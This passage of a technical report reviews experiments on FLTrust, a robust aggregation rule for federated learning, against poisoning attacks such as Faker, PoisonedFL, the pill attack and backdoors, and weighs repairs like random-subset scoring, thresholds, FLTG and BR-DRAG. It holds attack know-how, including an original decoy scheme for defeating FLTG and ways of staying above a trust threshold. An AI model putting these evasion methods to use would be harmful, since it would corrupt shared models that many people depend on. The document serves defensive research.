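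On CIFAR-10 with IID data, three of the four strengthened attacks caused higher error under FLTrust than under plain averaging. With the Krum attack, for example, the error was 0.89 under FLTrust and 0.70 under plain averaging. The attack already keeps its updates at an ordinary length, so FLTrust's rescaling gives little protection. If benign clients have low trust scores, weighting by trust can then give malicious clients more influence than equal weights would, as the earlier calculations showed.

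Some of the strengthened attacks' advantage may come from how Guo and colleagues selected their results. They tried six patterns for choosing and updating the pill and reported the most effective one, but a real attacker can't run the training six times to find it. This selection could explain small differences between attacks, but is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.11 to 0.58.

### An attack on acceptance boundaries

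*Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a paper from the same conference by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, does not list FLTrust among the 13 aggregation rules for its experiments, but its account of defences seems relevant. It describes them by the boundary around the updates they accept. A hard boundary excludes everything outside it, while softer ones reduce an update's weight. FLTrust does both, through its clipping and its trust weighting.

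The BAPerturb attack uses the last change to the global model to estimate where honest updates lie. It looks for an update that points in a similar direction but is at least a set distance away, then flips the signs of some entries.

A calculation for this report suggests that the first part would achieve little against FLTrust. The printed objective favors a high cosine and a small distance, subject to the minimum distance. Its best solution is a longer copy of the last global change, which meets that minimum without changing direction. FLTrust would rescale this copy, so it would do no harm.

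Flipping signs changes the update's direction. If the flipped entries make up a share p of the update's squared length, the cosine between the new and old updates is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.15, the cosine is 0.70, which is close to the best angle for a small group of attackers. But if the attacker picks new entries at random each round, the flips partly cancel, and the updates still move the model in the honest direction on average. An attacker who flipped the same important entries every round could do more harm. Testing FLTrust against both versions would show how much the choice of entries matters.

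### Tests in which FLTrust held

#### Fine-tuning an accurate model

FLTrust performed well in Perifanis and Pavlidis's October 2026 tests with their pretrained sketch classifier. It limited the backdoor described earlier and stopped the one partial label-flipping attack that worked under plain averaging.

In that attack, three of the ten clients relabelled circles as donuts. They held 64% of the circle drawings, far more than the five clients held in the failed attack. Under plain averaging, the final model mistook 12.6% of circles for donuts. Under FLTrust, it mistook 0.8%, compared with 0.6% without an attack, so the defence prevented about 98% of the damage. FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy, and training took only about 6% longer.

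The trust scores help explain these results. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, depending on the test, and malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29. When half the clients ran the backdoor attack, the malicious clients held 50% of the training data but received 27% of the trust.

These scores would be less reassuring against an attacker that controlled the angle of its updates. With a benign score of 0.40 and 20% malicious clients, the earlier formula gives a maximum sideways push of 0.22 times the length of the root update, while weighting the rescaled updates equally would limit it to 0.20 times that length. FLTrust had an advantage in this test because the malicious clients scored lower than the honest ones, but a better attack could have avoided those low scores. Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that their attackers did not adapt to the server's rule.

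With half the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate also kept rising over the last ten of the 50 rounds, from 3.0% to 4.0% under FLTrust and from 27.3% to 31.3% under plain averaging. The final rate under FLTrust was about an eighth of the rate under plain averaging, but it was rising about a quarter as fast, so longer training could have narrowed the relative gap.

Two features of the data favoured FLTrust. The root images came from the same distribution as the images used to measure accuracy, and about 80% of the images used to measure accuracy had already appeared in the central training. The clients held drawings that were difficult for the pretrained model, so an attack that harmed the model only on such drawings might have gone unnoticed. Perifanis and Pavlidis also ran each setting only once, so small differences may be chance.

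#### Sign flipping and label flipping

*FedReason* (2026) proposes using a large language model to help combine clients' updates, and compares this method with FLTrust. Three clients were malicious. There were apparently ten in total, since Krum excluded six honest clients whenever it selected an honest one. FLTrust's accuracy was about 87.8% without an attack, 86.0% under sign flipping and 86.2% under label flipping.

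Plain averaging fell to chance level under sign flipping and to 78.9% under label flipping. Median, trimmed mean and Krum reached only 51% to 57% under sign flipping. FLTrust beat the new method in all four runs (two attacks with two random seeds each), by about one percentage point on average. Because this result favours a rival, it is less likely to reflect settings chosen to suit the new method.

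FLTrust's accuracy fell by almost two points even though it gave the sign-flipping clients no weight, probably because the model lost those clients' honest contributions. It learned from ten clients' data in the run without an attack, but from only seven during the attack. If that is the cause, some of the measured damage would occur even with a perfect defence that excluded every attacker. A run with only the seven honest clients would separate this loss from any harm the malicious updates did.

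Label flipping was harder to detect. FLTrust's average detection round over the two seeds was 32.5. Its accuracy still stayed high, which suggests that the malicious clients' influence in earlier rounds did little lasting harm. The experiment used only two seeds and two simple attacks, so it doesn't show how FLTrust would fare against clients that shaped their updates to get high trust scores.

### A mixed comparison

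*FoggyTrust* compares FLTrust with a hierarchical version, and the results vary more by dataset. On MNIST, FLTrust was best or tied for best under label flipping and the Krum attack, while the hierarchical version did better under the Trim and Scaling attacks and without an attack. On CIFAR-10, all three of the paper's new methods beat FLTrust in every setting except label flipping.

In a label-flipping test on another dataset, plain averaging had the highest accuracy, at 89.4%, compared with 88.1% for FLTrust. The attack evidently did too little damage to justify the accuracy lost by using a defence. Without the comparison to plain averaging, FLTrust's accuracy would have looked like successful protection.

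### The results side by side

The table below combines these tests with some from earlier sections. For most studies, it shows one of the more damaging attacks. The design column separates attacks optimised against FLTrust from those only tested on it.

| Study and data | Root data | Malicious clients | Attack | What the attacker knows | Optimised against FLTrust? | Error without attack | Error with attack |
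|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 examples | 20% | Adaptive attack | All updates, the rule and the root update | Yes | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, IID | 100 test images | 20% | Faker | The rule and its own honest training | Yes, in a version that compares whole models | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 examples | 17% | PoisonedFL | The global models only | No | 0.35 | 0.89 |
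| Mouri and colleagues, Purchase-100 | 100 examples | 20% | XFED | Its own device and the global models | No | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| *Poisoning with A Pill*, MNIST, IID | Part of the training data | 20% | Trim with pill | Its own clients' data and updates | Partly | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Guo and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST, IID | Part of the training data | 20% | Trim with pill | Its own clients' data and updates | Partly | 0.11 | 0.58 |
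| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10, IID | Part of the training data | 20% | Krum with pill | Its own clients' data and updates | Partly | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches | 1,000 images | 30% | Label flipping | Its own data | No | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches | 1,000 images | 50% | Backdoor | Its own data | No | 0.024 | 0.025; trigger works 4.0% of the time |
| *FedReason* | Data held by the server | 30% | Sign flipping | Its own update | No | 0.12 | 0.14 |
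| *FedReason* | Data held by the server | 30% | Label flipping | Its own data | No | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Attackers who knew more did not always do more damage. Cao and colleagues' attacker knew everything and added 0.02 to the error on CIFAR-10, while the PoisonedFL attacker saw only the global models and added 0.54. The adaptive attack in the FLTrust paper probably did not use the attacker's knowledge well.

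The share of malicious clients doesn't explain why FLTrust held up in some papers and failed in others. It withstood label flipping by 30% of the clients but failed against PoisonedFL when 17% were malicious. The share does matter when everything else stays the same, as the Fashion-MNIST results with the pill show.

The tests differ more clearly in how the attackers chose their updates. FLTrust's clipping excludes sign-flipped updates when the root update is reasonably accurate. Simple label flipping and ordinary backdoor training don't control the update's angle, and Perifanis and Pavlidis measured lower scores for the clients that used them. PoisonedFL and the pill attack make changes that can build up over many rounds, and the pill attack is also designed to keep a high cosine similarity.

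Task difficulty also seems to matter. FLTrust lost most of its usefulness on CIFAR-10 under Faker, PoisonedFL and the pill attack, although the FLTrust paper had reported a large margin on the same dataset. On MNIST, the pill attack did little damage, but PoisonedFL still raised the error to 0.89, so an easy task does not guarantee safety. The pill attack may do more damage on CIFAR-10 because gradients vary more between examples on a harder task, which makes the root update less accurate when the root dataset is small. Measuring the root angle in each round would test this explanation.

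Perifanis and Pavlidis got favourable results under very different training conditions. Their model was already accurate, clients could change only its last layer, and the server used ten times as many root examples as most other tests. Each condition could help FLTrust, but the experiment changed them together. Testing them separately, for example by using 100 root images or letting clients train the whole network, would show which condition protects the model. The results also may not carry over to large language models, because fine-tuning one can involve many more parameters and far more varied inputs than training a ten-class sketch classifier.

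## Which changes to the scoring rule help?

An attack on FLTrust can succeed by keeping a positive trust score while pushing the model in another direction, or by exploiting errors in the root update. Most proposed repairs therefore add closer checks on updates or improve the root data. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

### Scoring a random subset of parameters

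Along with the Faker attack, *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* proposes a defence called similarity of partial parameters. The server waits until every client has submitted, then picks some parameters at random and computes the similarity on those alone. It picks again in each round, so an attacker can't know in advance which parameters the server will use.

Scoring a random subset of the parameters can help against an update that gets its score from very few of them. Suppose one parameter accounts for 60% of the root update's squared length, and a malicious update copies that parameter but reverses all the others. Its cosine is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so FLTrust gives it positive weight. If the server scores a random half of the parameters and the large one is not among them, the cosine is −1 and the update gets no weight. If the large one is among them, the cosine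 rises to 0.5. The average score over many rounds is therefore 0.25, above the original 0.2. It works better to draw several subsets and keep the lowest score. With ten draws, this update would get positive weight only about once in 1,000 rounds.

Scoring a random subset of the parameters doesn't expose a change that is spread over all of them, because any large random subset gives nearly the same cosine. In a network with 140,000 parameters whose changes follow a normal distribution, scoring a random half typically alters a cosine of 0.70 by about 0.001. Even a fairly concentrated attack would pass. If the malicious part were entirely in the roughly 280 parameters of the pill described earlier, a random half would contain about 140 of them, and the cosine would typically change by only 0.01.

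Wang and colleagues tested the defence against Faker, scoring about half the parameters. The table gives FLTrust's error rates with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | No attack | Faker | Faker, random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With half the clients malicious, the error was at most 0.03 above the rate without attack, but it is hard to see how the defence achieved this. Faker's multipliers are all positive, so the poisoned model has a positive cosine with the honest one on every possible subset, and FLTrust's cut-off at zero would not reject it. The server must have used a stricter test, but the description of the experiment gives no threshold.

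The paper also compares random subsets with a defence that rejects models with an abnormal error rate on clean data. The two defences' error rates match to two decimal places in all 54 settings. This could happen if both excluded exactly the malicious clients in every round and the training runs shared their random seeds. Otherwise, the match would be a surprising coincidence. Wang and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat random subsets, and an attacker could design one by spreading its changes evenly.

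### Scoring layer by layer

A single cosine over the whole model can miss a change in a small layer, because the larger layers dominate it. If a malicious client copies the root update but reverses a layer that accounts for 5% of the update's squared length, the cosine is still 0.90. Scoring each layer separately would give the reversed layer a cosine of −1.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation*, propose FedRoLA, a layered defence that needs no root data. In each layer, the server computes a similarity index for every client and flags those with the highest values, because malicious clients tend to resemble one another. It ignores any layer in which it flags half the clients or more. The server then takes a vote across the remaining layers, and reduces the influence of frequently flagged clients in later rounds.

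Across five existing attacks, including Min-Max and an attack by Fang and colleagues, FedRoLA detected 92.8% of malicious clients on average and wrongly flagged 6.4% of benign ones. None of these attacks targeted FedRoLA. Yan and colleagues then designed their own attack, SimAttack, which pushes against the expected signs of the global update as far as it can while keeping the malicious update about as similar to the other updates as they are to each other. SimAttack reduced the detection rate to between 47% and 78%, depending on the dataset and the similarity index.

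The damage to accuracy was much smaller. A malicious client that escapes detection does little harm if its update is close to an honest one. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the better version of FedRoLA fell from 60.4% under the strongest earlier attack to 59.2% under SimAttack, and FLTrust's fell from 59.1% to 58.3%.

Working layer by layer may not explain much of FedRoLA's advantage. When Yan and colleagues treated the whole network as a single layer, the better version's accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fell by up to 2.2 points on a set of smartphone sensor readings. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) applied Krum and another rule, neither of which uses root data, layer by layer, and the accuracy gains under attack were also mostly small.

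FLTrust could use the same idea by computing the cosine between a client's update and the root update in each layer and keeping the lowest. An informed attacker would then have to satisfy one condition per layer, which is not very hard. In a network with eight layers and more than a million parameters, these conditions fix only eight directions and leave over a million free. AutoAdapt, described earlier, already met nearly all of its layer-by-layer limits.

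### A minimum score above zero

A server could reject every update whose cosine falls below some threshold τ instead of only those below zero. This requires no extra computation, but τ has to be low enough to accept benign clients' updates and high enough to reject malicious updates that a threshold of zero would accept.

A threshold of 0.5 still admits updates up to 60 degrees from the root update. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and benign cosines of 0.6, the attacker's best cosine for a sideways push is 0.66, so this threshold doesn't affect the attack. If benign cosines are 0.2, the threshold strengthens the attack by rejecting all the benign clients. The attacker then controls the whole aggregate update, and the sideways push rises from 0.34 to 0.87 times the length of the root update.

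Low scores may not be unusual among honest clients. In the sketch classifier tests by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the average honest client scored about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would have excluded it. Such a threshold would exclude clients with unusual data first, and the model would learn least from them.

A threshold is more useful against updates that oppose the clean update. With a root angle of θ, such updates have a cosine of less than sin θ with the root update, so a threshold of sin θ excludes them all. If benign updates have a cosine of b with the clean update, and their errors are independent of the root update's errors, their average score is b·cos θ. The server can therefore exclude all the harmful updates and keep the average benign client only if

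sin θ ≤ τ ≤ b·cos θ

which is possible when tan θ ≤ b. For b = 0.6, the root angle can be at most 31 degrees, and for b = 0.2 at most 11 degrees. The threshold works only when the root data are already good.

A very low threshold, such as 0.05, would filter out PoisonedFL's random-direction updates while excluding few benign clients, if benign scores are clearly higher. An informed attacker would mix in a small part of the last global change to exceed the threshold. More than 99% of the update's length would still be in the attacker's chosen direction, and the update would receive a positive trust score in every round instead of about half of them.

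### Testing each update on the root data

The server can also apply each client's update to the model and measure the loss or accuracy on the root data. Wang and colleagues' comparison defence does this, and so does the BANT method described earlier.

For small steps, a loss test adds little to FLTrust, because a positive cosine with the root update already means that the step lowers the root loss. The test adds more when steps are long enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, or when the server measures the loss on all its root examples but computes the root update from a small batch.

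A test of the loss on the root data can't detect damage that those data don't show, such as a backdoor or an attack on a class missing from them. An attacker with similar data can run the same test and shrink the malicious part of its update until the loss falls.

*Bant* (2025) points out that honest updates may also raise the loss, because each client computes its gradient from a random sample of its data. Rejecting every update that does so would discard useful updates, especially near the end of training, when honest updates contain mostly noise.

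The main drawback is the extra computation on the server. With 100 clients and 100 root examples, the server makes 10,000 predictions per round, in addition to its own training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the error-rate defence took 1.118 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for scoring a random quarter of the parameters.

*Malicious or Benign?* combines cosine similarity with a Shapley value, which measures how much adding a client changes the loss and accuracy of different groups of clients. This is meant to separate malicious updates from benign but unusual ones. The method also corrects malicious updates by projection instead of discarding them. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten clients, so large systems have to approximate them.

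### Comparing clients with one another

A rule can use the root update to filter clients and then set their weights by comparing them with each other. *FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) first discards every update whose cosine with the root update is negative, as FLTrust does. From the remaining clients, it picks as a reference the one whose update is least similar to the previous aggregate update. Each remaining client then gets a weight of 1 minus its cosine with the reference, so clients that resemble the reference count for less.

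The server uses the root update only to decide which clients pass the filter, so bias in the root data no longer carries over directly into the weights. The table gives MNIST accuracy in percent. The adaptive attack appears to be the one from the FLTrust paper.

| Bias probability | FLTrust, no attack | FLTG, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | FLTG, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
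| 0.4 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| 0.6 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 9.8 | 94.3 |
| 0.8 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 9.8 | 93.7 |
| 1.0 | 35.5 | 92.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

FLTG stayed accurate at bias levels where FLTrust collapsed, and it lost no accuracy when every client was honest. But the attack targeted FLTrust's weights, and a malicious client can exploit FLTG by making itself the reference.

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and want to push the model in a sideways direction v. One acts as a decoy and sends an update pointing along −v, while the other 19 send updates along v. All 20 tilt very slightly towards the root update, which gets them past the filter. Once the previous aggregate update contains some movement along v, the decoy is the client least similar to it and becomes the reference. The other malicious clients have a cosine of almost −1 with the decoy, so each gets a weight of nearly 2. Benign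 clients are roughly perpendicular to it and get a weight of about 1. The sideways push is then

19·2 / (19·2 + 80·1) ≈ 0.32

times the length of the root update. With benign cosines of 0.6, the most an attacker can achieve against FLTrust is 0.16. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, and noise in real updates might weaken it, but Wen and colleagues would need to rule it out before claiming robustness against informed attackers.

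### Pulling updates towards the root update

FLTrust reduces the weight of a suspicious update but leaves its direction alone. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, change the direction as well. Their method, BR-DRAG, mixes each rescaled update ḡᵢ with the root update and then takes an equal average:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)·ḡᵢ + λᵢ·g₀, with λᵢ = 0.5·(1 − cᵢ)

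The experiments used a setting of 0.5. The server leaves an update unchanged if it matches the root update and replaces it with the root update if it is an exact reversal.

This limits an attacker better than FLTrust's weights do. Measured in lengths of the root update, the forward part of vᵢ is (1 + cᵢ²)/2, so every client moves the model forward by at least half a length, whatever it sends. The sideways part is largest at a cosine of 0.5, where it reaches 0.65. Twenty malicious clients out of 100 can therefore push the model sideways by at most 0.13, however low the benign scores are. Under FLTrust, the limit is 0.16 when benign cosines are 0.6 and 0.34 when they are 0.2.

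BR-DRAG depends much more on the root data than FLTrust does. A benign update with a cosine of 0.2 has 40% of its content replaced by the root update, which loses information that the client had and the server did not. If the root update is wrong, its errors enter the model even when every client is honest. Including the root update as one more client raised FLTrust's error in the tests described earlier. BR-DRAG gives the root update far more weight, but Xiao and colleagues tested it with 2,000 to 6,000 root examples instead of 100.

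With 30% malicious clients flipping the signs of their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points in two settings. These comparisons are doubtful because the formula the paper gives for FLTrust replaces each client's direction with the root update's direction, so the clients would affect only how far the model moves. In a second comparison, the clients keep their directions, but the server doesn't divide by the sum of the trust scores. With scores of 0.2, this makes each step a fifth as long as FLTrust's. BR-DRAG's faster progress could come partly from its longer steps.

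Xiao and colleagues also tested Min-Max and Min-Sum, which they call adaptive attacks. Both are designed to get past defences that measure distances between clients' updates, which BR-DRAG doesn't do. An attacker who knew BR-DRAG's rule would aim for a cosine of 0.5, or target whatever the root data don't cover.

### Better root data

Improving the root data makes the reference itself more accurate, which most changes to the formula can't do. The earlier estimate for sampling noise gives tan θ = r/√B, where B is the number of root examples in a round's batch and r measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. The condition for a useful threshold, tan θ ≤ b, then becomes

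B ≥ (r/b)²

If r is 10, the server needs 278 examples per round when b is 0.6 and 2,500 when b is 0.2.

A provider that knows the classes can easily improve the root dataset's coverage by drawing equally from each, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did. Each batch also needs to cover every class. If a root dataset has ten examples of each of ten classes, a random batch of 32 misses at least one class in about one round in six. Drawing three or four examples of every class for each batch avoids this with no drawback.

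BR-DRAG's accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from the root data but not from the clients' data. It also fell as they replaced up to 10% of the root examples with corrupted ones.

Collecting new root examples in every round removes the sampling error that persists between rounds and makes a stolen copy of the root dataset less useful. But at 32 new examples per round, 2,000 rounds would require 64,000 labelled examples. Continuous collection also gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned examples.

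Synthetic examples could fill gaps for classes or conditions that are hard to collect, but they bring in their generator's errors. If the server generates them from the global model, malicious clients can also influence the root data through that model. In the PoisonedFL tests, images reconstructed from global models were realistic enough to train on, but that doesn't show they would be safe as a reference.

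Another option is to use several root datasets, each suited to a group of similar clients. *FoggyTrust* scores clients on intermediate servers called fog nodes, which report to a central server. It claims an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under the Krum and Trim attacks. Separate root datasets can reduce the mismatch between root and client data, but someone has to collect clean data for every group. If the central server gives every group equal weight, an attacker gains most by joining the smallest group.

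Giving the root data to a third party doesn't solve the mismatch. *FL-OA* (2026) notes that in an earlier system, where a third party holds the root dataset and audits the updates, the root data still has a different distribution from the devices' data. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) replaces private root data with a public benchmark and has participants evaluate one another. With 20% of clients reversing their gradients on CIFAR-10, it reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust. That is a good result given that nobody had to collect root data, but an attacker can also download a public benchmark and shape its updates to do well on it.

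### Costs and secure aggregation

The next table compares what a provider gives up with each change. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so any rule that scores clients individually needs an additional private computation.

| Change | Accuracy with honest clients | Extra server work compared with FLTrust | Use with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Probably little loss | Very little | Clients must commit to their updates before the server picks the subset |
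| Layer-by-layer scores | Clients with one unusual layer lose influence | Little | One private score per layer |
| Minimum score | Clients with unusual data drop out | None | A private comparison with the threshold |
| Loss or accuracy test | Some honest updates fail | One evaluation per client | Very difficult, because the server has to run each client's model |
| Comparison with a reference client | No loss on MNIST | One or two more cosines per client | Private comparisons between clients |
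| Pulling towards the root update | Depends on the root data | Little | A private cosine and a correction for each client |
| Better root data | Should improve | Longer training on the root data | No further change |

Xiao and colleagues measured how long the server works per round in BR-DRAG and found that it takes 139% to 153% of an average client's training time on equal hardware. The server probably spends most of that time training on the root data, which FLTrust also requires.

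*Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* (2026) combines trust scores with secure aggregation to detect attacks on networks of medical devices. The server computes cosine scores from sketches, which are short summaries of the updates. The updates are masked when they enter the sum, and already weighted by trust and amount of data. A sketch made by random projection to k numbers preserves a cosine to within roughly 1/√k, so 10,000 numbers give an error of about 0.01.

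The weak point is that a malicious client could send the sketch of an honest update and then mask a different update, of any direction and length. To prevent this, the server would need a cryptographic proof that the sketch matches the masked update and that the client has rescaled the update correctly. The schemes by Xia and colleagues avoid a separate sketch by computing their polynomial score on the encoded update.
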